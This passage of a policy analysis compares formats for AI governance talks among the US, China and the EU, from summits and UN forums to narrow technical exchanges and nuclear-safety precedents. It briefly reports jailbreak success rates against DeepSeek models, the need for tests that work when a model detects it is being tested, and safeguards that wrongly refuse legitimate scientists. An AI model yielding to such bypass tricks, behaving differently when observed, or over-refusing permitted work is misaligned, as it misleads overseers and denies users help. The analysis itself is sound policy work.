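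The series has since become less regular. The meeting planned for 2020 did not take place until 2022, partly online, and produced no joint statement, according to CPSC's *Product Safety Summits*. The eighth summit, in Hangzhou, dealt mainly with online shopping. It took place in April 2024, according to CPSC's *The 8th Trilateral Summit on Consumer Product Safety* (2024), a month before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The US was to host the next one in 2026, but there is no public sign that it has done so. One possible reason is that the CPSC had too few commissioners for a quorum until September, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

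The shipping regulators' talks resemble AI regulation more closely, because they concerned a few large companies that all three governments had to supervise. In 2013 the world's three largest container lines, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, announced an alliance called P3. The US Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) invited European and Chinese officials to Washington that December. According to FreightWaves' *Same Players, Different Rules*, FMC chairman Mario Cordero compared the regulators to baseball umpires: "Our respective leagues have different rules, but we have the same players."

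The meeting was deliberately modest. According to the FMC, a head of unit led the European delegation and a deputy director-general led the Chinese one. The three sides explained their procedures to each other. The American review lasted 45 days, while the EU and China both looked more closely at alliances with over 30% of a market. Hubert de Broca, who led the European delegation, said that such meetings were "not forums to discuss particular deals" and that each authority had to reach its own decision. In June 2014, China's Ministry of Commerce blocked P3, which the American and European authorities had allowed to go ahead. The Chinese delegation in Washington had come from the transport ministry, so the Americans and Europeans had not been talking to the officials who later blocked the alliance.

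That disagreement did not end the talks. The regulators met again in Belgium in 2015, China in 2017, Washington in 2019 and online in 2021, when they discussed the pandemic's disruption of shipping. FMC's *International Shipping Competition Agencies Meet* (2021) records a plan to meet in Beijing in 2023, but there is no known report of that meeting.

Both series probably lasted because the participants already had the powers they needed and could use what they learned in their daily work. Neither series required anyone to give up the right to make their own decisions. This also made both easy to drop, since missing a meeting had few consequences for anyone.

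Cooperation on AI would be harder in some respects. A test for hacking ability might have a military use, unlike a test for lead paint. China also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate on toys, because its factories needed Western customers and European inspectors could keep their products out. The US and China sell each other far less AI. Cordero's comparison still fits the EU's position quite well, because American and Chinese developers both have customers in Europe.

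### Has anyone proposed three-way AI talks?

No government appears to have publicly proposed AI talks among these three. The nearest thing to a proposal comes from Brown, a professor in London, who thinks Europe should work out good arguments for joining the next US-China conversation. Brown does not say what those arguments might be.

None of the three parties officially prefers a three-party format. Brussels and Beijing both favour the UN, which is planning a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, while Washington prefers to deal with Beijing alone. A meeting of three falls between these options in size and might be an acceptable compromise, but someone would have to propose it.

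### Observer, host or linked talks

The EU could join as an observer instead of a full participant. It would attend US-China sessions and receive the papers, but it could not block a deal. The US and China would therefore need to trust it less, though it could still leak information. The EU would learn of common testing methods early enough to object or adapt, but it would have to stay silent while the US and China discussed rules for companies that it regulates.

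Hosting would give the EU even less of a say. Switzerland hosted the 2024 Geneva talks but was not a party to them. A European host could arrange separate meetings with each delegation and might learn the results sooner. But Washington and Beijing have had no trouble finding places to meet, so they have little need of a European host.

A third possibility is linked two-way talks, in which each pair meets separately but all three work from the same documents. Two of the three links partly exist. The US and China have agreed on an incident channel. The EU and China held the second meeting of their trade and investment mechanism on 8 and 9 October and reached 16 points of agreement, some on export controls, according to Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (2026). Their ministers plan to talk by video in January and meet again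 in March 2027. The EU-China mechanism has no AI group, and Brussels and Washington have had no such link since the Trade and Technology Council lapsed.

In linked two-way talks, each government judges one partner at a time, so its doubts about the other two don't multiply, and a probability of 0.8 is high enough even for a leaders' meeting. A quarrel between two governments also need not stop either from meeting the third. Similarly, the product safety summits grew out of two-way arrangements that could continue without the summits.

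The weakness of this arrangement is in passing information along. Suppose Beijing warned Washington that an AI agent was spreading through cloud servers, some of them in Ireland. Unless the two governments had already agreed that either could forward a warning, American officials would have to ask Beijing's permission before telling the EU, which might take hours.

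## The general sit-down: talks with a broad agenda

Governments can take up AI at a general sit-down instead of linking separate talks. The Trump-Xi summits of 2026 were of this kind, with AI on the agenda alongside coal, tariffs and pandas. The large AI gatherings that began in 2023 were too, and American, Chinese and EU officials were all present at several of them.

### Trading one issue for another

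A broad agenda can produce deals that governments would refuse on any single issue. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979) that linking issues helps when each one, taken alone, would mostly benefit one side. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Deal | Value to Washington | Value to Beijing |
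|---|---|---|
| China shares safety test results | 3 | −1 |
| The US eases some chip controls | −2 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 3 |
| Both, plus a US concession on Taiwan | −5 | 8 |

Beijing and Washington would both gain from exchanging the results for eased controls, though neither would make its concession for nothing. If Beijing then insists on including Taiwan, Washington leaves the talks and the two governments lose the parts they could have agreed on. Something similar seems to have happened at the 2017 EU-China summit, where a joint climate statement went unsigned amid a dispute over trade.

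Even a package that both sides like is hard to carry out. Washington could restore its chip controls in a day, but Beijing could never take back results it had already shared, so each would want the other to go first. Linkage also makes little sense for things both sides want anyway, such as an incident channel. Tying the channel to chips would only give each government a reason to withhold it.

The most encouraging precedent is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which the US, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed. Moscow wanted acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, while Western governments wanted promises on human rights and freer contact between people. The Act also provided for 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, so a very general negotiation between distrustful powers did produce a specific confidence-building measure. But the negotiation took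 about two years, and AI developers would replace their models several times in that period.

### Authority, and an excuse to meet

Bargains like these need leaders, or ministers close to them, because officials who run safety tests cannot offer chip licences. A large gathering also lets governments talk without the awkwardness of asking for a meeting. DW reported that Vance held talks with von der Leyen on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although he had come to attack European regulation.

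However, attending the same event does not oblige officials to talk to each other. At the official dinner in Paris, Vance left just before the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak, according to Worldcrunch.

Old grievances can also use up the time. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, former US official Ryan Hass calls the 2024 US-China talks in Geneva "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Those talks were supposed to cover only AI. If a meeting also covers trade and Taiwan, each delegation can raise many more complaints, and nobody can rule them off-topic.

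### Does breadth make agreements shallow?

A broad agenda is different from a broad membership, but large meetings usually have both. The best-known argument about membership draws on *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. They pointed out that governments may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat and so need more enforcement.

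This suggests a trade-off between breadth and depth, because every reluctant member pulls a common rule down towards what it will accept. But in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that this conclusion depends on assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If each can accept a different obligation, a reluctant newcomer need not hold back the rest.

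Suppose that three governments would let foreign specialists repeat eight, five and two of their safety tests a year:

| Agreement | Tests repeated each year |
|---|---|
| All three, same number for each | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| The two most willing, same number for each | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| All three, each with its own number | 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 |

Trade agreements often work like the last row, since each member of the World Trade Organization has its own list of maximum tariffs. But governments that choose their own obligations may promise only what they had already planned, which would leave the agreement broad but shallow. Gilligan's solution also suits promises about a government's own conduct better than shared secrets. If a member contributes two tests and sees the results of fifteen, the others may suspect it of spying.

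### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits are a rough test of this argument. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

| Summit | Senior US representative | Senior Chinese representative | Who endorsed the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris | Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
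| Paris, February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing | More than 60 governments, including China and the EU but not the US |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | White House adviser Michael Kratsios | Vice Minister Chen Jiachang | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US and China |

Harris appears beside von der Leyen in the second day's group photograph, which plawiuk reposted from Reuters in *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023). Wu shared a stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). The news site Sifted considered getting senior American and Chinese officials to one table a diplomatic success, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023). In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending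 the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Britain included China in the discussion of principles at Bletchley but kept it at some distance from the more practical work on testing, which took place in a smaller group. On the second day, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies to collaborate on testing new models for national security risks. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. According to The Japan Times (2023), China's science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, but Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the official photograph.

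Bletchley had lasting results, none of which required a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to test models, and the US set up one of its own. The UK Parliament records that the summit also led to a "State of the Science" report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This became the International AI Safety Report, whose newest edition Bengio presented in New Delhi.

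In Paris, the US and Britain refused to sign the AI declaration. The British government cited national security and "global governance", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, while Vance spoke against excessive regulation. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reports that more than 60 governments signed. The text covered only civilian AI, as Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows. A separate Paris statement calling for limits on fully autonomous weapons had less than half as much support, with only 26 of 60 countries backing it, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*.

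The clearest practical result of the Paris summit was a system through which AI developers publish how they manage risks. It came from the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the OECD runs it, so a smaller group without China had again done the work.

The United States returned as a signatory in New Delhi. Kratsios led its delegation, which included two under secretaries, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University, reported that Chen spoke for China at the plenary. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026) reproduces the declaration and lists its endorsers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, while "risk" and "safety" do not appear at all. The draft of 10 February in the Council of the EU's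 *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) is almost identical, so officials had settled the wording more than a week before the delegations met.

*India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) also lists among the summit's results a promise by AI companies to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages, and India's entry into the US-led Pax Silica alliance. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that participants had urgently discussed national security and loss of control "in the corridors", but that neither topic was included in the official outcome.

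Between 2023 and 2026 the number of endorsers tripled and catastrophic harm disappeared from the text. A trade-off between breadth and depth may explain little of this, since the US also changed presidents and India wanted a summit about spreading AI. The Paris text had fewer signatories than the New Delhi one, and the US still would not sign it. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure, the Bletchley declaration was shallow too, because it obliged nobody to test anything. The summits do show how a text loses content when the host wants every major power to sign.

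Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) finds some hope in the American signature, which may show that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules. That seems right, and it fits the Carolina Principles that Washington and Beijing signed later in the year. But Washington may be willing to sign such texts mainly because they are voluntary.

### The UN dialogue in Geneva

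The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the broadest forum. All 193 member states could take part in its first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with companies, academics and civil society. Its agenda covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights.

The American delegate was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). She spoke about adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, spoke for the EU and warned against a race to the bottom. Neither was senior enough to strike a bargain across issues, which removes one of the main advantages of a broad agenda. The US attendance is still notable because in February Michael Kratsios had criticised the same dialogue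 for its "general atmosphere of fear" and declared, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

The session seems to have produced no text for governments to sign. Its most useful result was probably the first report of a 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel declined to recommend policies because its chairs thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The second session is in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

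The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is a reasonable priority for a country with few data centres and AI engineers. It also means that a forum in which governments set the agenda will spend much of its time on access to AI, even if the US, China and the EU all want to discuss dangerous models.

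### Shanghai and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days later, China used its annual AI conference in Shanghai to launch its own institution. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July with representatives of 28 other countries. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi opened the conference the next day, whereas China had sent only a vice minister to the New Delhi summit.

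WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Any state may join, and the council can admit others as observers. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's priorities as providing training and technology to developing countries, matching AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and supporting the UN.

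At a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, Western specialists called WAICO mostly "optics" and said that few African countries had taken part. They were wrong about African participation, since ten of the 29 original signatories were African and three more African countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's list. The evidence on optics is mixed. The National People's Congress Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November, and three days later Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to do so and that WAICO had 38 founding members. Ratification suggests that Beijing means to build the organisation, but WAICO has yet to show what it can do for its members.

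WAICO is of little direct use for a three-way dialogue, because neither the US nor any EU country belongs to it. Observer status would let American or European officials listen without joining. Washington is unlikely to ask for it, and if the EU asked alone, it would annoy Washington and gain only access to meetings about training and technology transfer.

### Legitimacy and secrets

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. Wide participation also matters in practice, because criminals can run an open-weight model from almost any country, and a government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it. R. David Edelman, who takes part in unofficial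 US-China talks on AI, said in the Brookings podcast that poorer countries feel they are "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI".

Edelman also explained why large bodies struggle. If national governments cannot keep up with AI, international organisations may find it even harder. Intergovernmental meetings also generally exclude the companies that build the technology. And two countries dominate AI. According to the UN panel, the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so an agreement among all the other countries would not apply to most of that capacity.

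Larger meetings are also more likely to leak secrets. If each government independently had a 1% chance of leaking a sensitive test result, the chance of a leak would be about 3% with three governments, 25% with the 29 parties at Bletchley, and 86% with all 193 UN members. The 1% figure is invented, and some governments leak far more than others, but no sensible official would tell 193 delegations how a model fails a biological weapons test.

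The argument from legitimacy is therefore strong for talks about rules that other countries would have to follow, but weak for talks about the details of dangerous capabilities. Defining an AI incident belongs with the rules, because it doesn't require sharing secrets and a warning system works better if governments everywhere report the same kinds of event.

Tanner and colleagues report that specialists doubted the UN would achieve much on AI unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. One compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra. If the US and China agree on a definition of what their incident channel is for, they could present it at the New York session in May 2027 and invite others to use it. That would require little of them and would partly answer Cai's complaint about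 a closed club.

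## The narrow exchange on specific technical risks

In July 2026, two months before the first AI talks under Trump, MacCarthy and Schonander made the fullest case for specific cooperation. They want American and Chinese government specialists to meet often to share how they assess and reduce a few named dangers. The two sides would not exchange promises to adopt tests or hold back models.

Their initial list covers hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code, that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. The specialists would compare how they red-team models (attack them to expose weaknesses) and how they control models after release. They would not discuss chip controls or Chinese access to American models, and Washington would not press China to give up open-weight models. Red lines and limits on releasing models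 could follow once the talks had restored "a minimum level of trust".

### Parallel action

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes "AI safety in parallel", an approach in which each country makes its own models safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Although governments rarely help a rival for nothing in return, each country has a reason to do so here, because the effects of an accident or attack involving a foreign model could cross the border.

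Chinese models make this reason concrete for the US. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite US government research which found that R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for getting round safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. Newer Chinese models may do better, but anyone in the US can still download the old ones.

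American specialists could also learn from the exchange. Sheehan points out that China has spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing, with technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. Knight and Singer report that in 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in seven areas of severe risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. But they think China needs much more testing capacity to make the exchange worthwhile.

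Sheehan also hopes that talks will stop each government from assuming that the other has abandoned safety to win the race. Officials can easily say that they take a danger "very seriously", but expertise is hard to fake, and a long conversation between specialists tends to reveal whether they have worked on it. Sheehan acknowledges that expertise doesn't guarantee that a government will act on what it knows. A government that understands a dangerous capability well may also be better at exploiting it.

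Sheehan would refuse to trade chips for safety work, and would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only that trade, because AI safety needs sustained effort that a half-hearted concession would not produce. This reasoning seems right for research and testing, but it is less convincing for simple steps that outsiders can check, such as publishing a test report, because even a reluctant government can take them.

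### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the two sides choose to discuss only whether an AI model helps an untrained person do laboratory work that could lead to a biological weapon. Knight and Singer suggest discussing "wet-lab proxy studies", in which researchers measure whether AI makes people faster or more accurate at harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

The delegations first need to agree on who counts as untrained, what counts as finishing a task, and what each side will keep secret. The secrets would include real pathogens and the exact instructions testers use to get help from a model. These terms could fit on two pages, which officials could exchange before anyone travels.

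Next they compare how they test. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which both countries test the same model:

| | Finished the tasks with the model | Finished without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American test | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100, using internet search | 10 points |
| Chinese test | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100, using a printed manual | 18 points |

The model looks nearly twice as dangerous in the Chinese test, but only because the comparison group had less help. If both governments restricted models that scored above 15 points, China would restrict this model and the other government would release it. The specialists can discover this without sharing any information about pathogens.

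The delegations then compare remedies, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Knight and Singer complain that current safeguards fail against skilled attackers and also refuse too many legitimate scientists. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly refusing 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and refuse about 10,000 harmless ones. The delegations could compare such error rates without revealing how their filters recognise a dangerous request.

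The two sides would write a short record stating that their comparison groups differ and why each side prefers its own. Neither would have to change its choice. In September the two governments could not publish a common name for their dialogue, so agreeing on a list of their differences would be progress.

Before going home, the participants set a date for the next meeting. In the meantime, the Americans might run a test with printed manuals and the Chinese one with internet search, simply because each side wants to know the result. At the next meeting, they could compare results and test a newer model.

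### Safety knowledge that builds capability

Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also make it better at other work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling language models to "think step by step", which greatly improved their performance on many tasks. Some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability can also give a rival a target for developing that ability. Specialists who explain how AI could attack a power grid may have to describe the grid's weak points.

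Sheehan would accept a small leak of this kind. He argues that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the US would probably want even its adversaries to use it. This holds unless the US considers each 1% of extra Chinese capability at least 12.5 times as bad as each 1% of extra safety is good. But nobody can reliably measure either percentage before sharing the technique, and an intelligence agency would probably weigh safety against capability very differently from a safety researcher.

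The risk of a leak also means the talks require more trust. If sharing sensitive techniques raised the possible loss from the expert exchange in the earlier example from 1 to 4, the trust threshold would rise from about 0.33 to 0.67, not far below the 0.75 for a leaders' meeting.

Knight and Singer propose discussing how to run a test but not what is in it. Another approach is to choose topics that add little capability. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, suggests discussing how to keep AI systems safe when they interact and how to detect when one behaves dangerously.

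Remedies are harder to share safely than test designs. Knight and Singer would discuss filters and other tools outside the model but rule out methods that depend on its inner workings. This limit would protect trade secrets, but outside filters do little for open-weight models, the kind China mostly produces, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave the filter out. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), says careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Developers would have to reveal a good deal about how they train their models to explain this filtering in detail.

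### Which technical work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. They then looked for these dangers in four areas of safety work.

| Area | Example | A danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | A partner builds in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance |
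| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government steers the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the cluster to build something harmful |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of hacking ability | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluation, though they do not advise against cooperating on the last two. Verification only confirms or refutes a claim someone has already made. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model is evaluation, while checking the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset is verification and may reveal much less. They compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors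 of a fixed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws, they suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find faults.

This ranking is a problem for MacCarthy and Schonander, who put testing at the centre of the talks. Knight and Singer's rule removes part of the difficulty, because an agreed way of choosing comparison groups is closer to a protocol than to a joint test. The paper examines the risks of cooperation but not how much good each kind would do, so the safest topics could be the least useful. All its authors worked at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might rank the dangers differently.

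American and Chinese researchers already share much of this knowledge. They write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans working on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Official talks would add little by repeating published research, so the useful material is likely to be what companies and agencies have not published, which also includes their secrets.

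### Nuclear safety between rivals

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied cases in which the US helped, or failed to help, its rivals with nuclear safety. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and early versions of the devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away weapons secrets, as Bucknall and colleagues note.

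More complex technology was harder to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Ding's finding that sharing it requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. By this standard, advice on choosing a comparison group, like the early locks, should be easier to share than a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

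Earlier contact was also an important reason for the success of US-Soviet cooperation, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Its absence hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other conditions tended to favour sharing. RAND suggests that Washington may need some engagement with Beijing now if it wants the option of working together on AI safety later.

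American and Chinese nuclear scientists eventually got to know each other. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes a 1978 visit by 12 Chinese scientists to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory he later directed. The hosts kept them away from classified work. Hecker credits cooperation with helping China build a modern nuclear regulator and better protect its nuclear materials. He took part in much of this work, so he has reason to think well of it, but a Chinese regulator that can prevent a reactor accident is good for everyone.

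Hecker also describes a friendly visit that gave the Americans intelligence, an outcome that would worry any security officer. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, agreed to return to China only if he could see its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels, picked up some rock samples with his hosts' permission and gave them to Los Alamos. The laboratory wanted to know how well the ground there carried the shock of an explosion, because this can help foreign monitors estimate the size of a test.

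Keeping cooperation narrow did not protect US-China nuclear contacts from politics. The two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts kept meeting, first in a technical programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese partners from 2014 to 2020 (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*), and again in July 2026, when NTI and two Chinese organisations held another unofficial round at the centre. Knight and Singer want AI talks "divorced from the ups and downs" of the wider relationship, and on this evidence unofficial talks are more likely to achieve that than official ones.

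### What unofficial talks have produced

The Singapore Consensus is the most substantial recent product of expert contact. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei, and a research academy under China's industry ministry. A member of the EU's AI Office also contributed, so experts from all three powers have already worked on a common text. The listed affiliations include no US government agency.

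Bengio and colleagues call for harder tests of hacking ability, studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's skills, and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. They also want better safeguards for open-weight models. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, and describes the rules on each in places including the US, China and the EU. It is much easier to agree on research than on prohibitions, and the document is presented as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document. Still, officials planning a first exchange could take their questions from it.

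The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Western and Chinese scientists together and issue joint statements. Bucknall and colleagues report that participants at a meeting in Venice named verification as a possible area for cooperation, and the Bucknall paper later reached a similar view. This suggests that the dialogues have some influence on researchers, but evidence that they influence governments is harder to find.

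Brookings and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman says such talks let experts explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". Edelman, who has worked in the US government, says officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies". Hass describes progress as jagged: some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and others suddenly get a lot done.

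Neither names an official policy that the talks changed. The governments have since taken up subjects that the experts had discussed, including the danger of terrorists using AI. But Mythos would probably have put that on the agenda anyway. The talks may have helped officials prepare, which would be useful but nearly impossible to prove from outside.

### McGuire's pressure and Triolo's red lines

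In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, Chris McGuire supports, for now, a narrow dialogue on safety that leaves out export controls. He eventually wants an agreement with real limits, but considers an effective one "unattainable" as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. MacCarthy and Schonander instead present him as wanting the dialogue to produce limits on AI development in both countries.

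McGuire's disagreement with them is about what Washington should do outside the talks. He would apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the chip controls, which he thinks could widen the American lead in AI from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. Beijing would then have more to fear from American AI, and so more reason to accept an agreement that also placed modest limits on the US.

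The nuclear record supports this only in part. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The study also argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. That suggests a larger American lead would make Beijing less willing to sign an agreement. But Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, when the US still had far more warheads. McGuire credits the Cuban Missile Crisis, nine months earlier, with frightening both sides into agreeing. A technical exchange can begin without settling this argument.

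MacCarthy and Schonander quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who does not expect arms control either but thinks the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines around AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. They reply that this is more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase.

They were too pessimistic about the mechanism, since the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September. So far they have been right about the red lines. The dispute over Moonshot would make it harder to agree on a red line against model theft. A red line against hacking would restrict both governments' own intelligence services, which neither government has shown any wish to do.

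Crisis rules do not have to wait for trust, though red lines probably do. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, opposes binding commitments but supports crisis channels, citing the Cold War hotline. Such channels are of little use if nobody answers. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gives the example of the Chinese balloon that crossed the US in 2023, when crisis lines went unused.

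Technical talks could make an incident channel more useful, because specialists who already share definitions would understand an alert faster. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes combining the two, with routine exchanges on risks, procedures for reporting incidents and a joint review after an incident. Combining them seems better than MacCarthy and Schonander's sequence if the crisis rules cover only who calls whom and what they say.

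### If the obstacle is political

Even full agreement among experts may change very little. Kimmel writes that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or were derailed by unrelated disputes. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. An exchange that improved the methods would not provide those incentives.

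Part of the trouble may be bureaucratic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution with the technical ability to test models, authority over national security and the means to conduct diplomacy. Specialists might therefore agree on a better test that nobody at home is responsible for adopting.

Sheehan would reply that the most important decisions are made within each country anyway, so the talks only need to improve those decisions. Knight and Singer offer an example from biology. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly altered the DNA of twin babies. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that parents pass on to their children and set up a national ethics committee. Many of China's rules in this area now match those in Europe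 and North America, at least on paper, although no treaty required this.

Unlike gene-edited babies, however, a stronger AI model would give Beijing an advantage over Washington. The exchange is therefore most likely to change practice where improving safety means giving up little competitive advantage, as with a better comparison group or a more accurate filter. It is much less likely to persuade either government to delay a model that its companies are ready to release.

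## Choosing a format, a rank and a delegation

The formats described so far differ in how many governments take part, as with a three-party format, and in how many topics they cover, as with a general sit-down or a narrow exchange. Rank is a separate choice, since either kind of talks can involve presidents or heads of unit.

A government can therefore choose the number of parties, their rank and the breadth of the agenda separately. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came from two presidents and covered one narrow point. The September 2026 talks in New York brought together senior negotiators from two governments to discuss a broad agenda. A three-party meeting of regulators on a narrow topic is just as possible. Officials from the EU's AI Office could spend two days with American and Chinese counterparts comparing what each counts as a serious AI incident, much as the shipping regulators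 explained their procedures to one another.

### Five combinations

The ratings below are judgements based on the meetings since 2023, and an official who had read the confidential records might rate several items differently.

| Combination | Trust needed | Authority to act | Risk of leaks | Cost of failure | Legitimacy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China leaders, broad agenda | High, unless trade brings them together anyway | High | Low, since test details rarely come up | High | Low |
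| US-China specialists, narrow agenda | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
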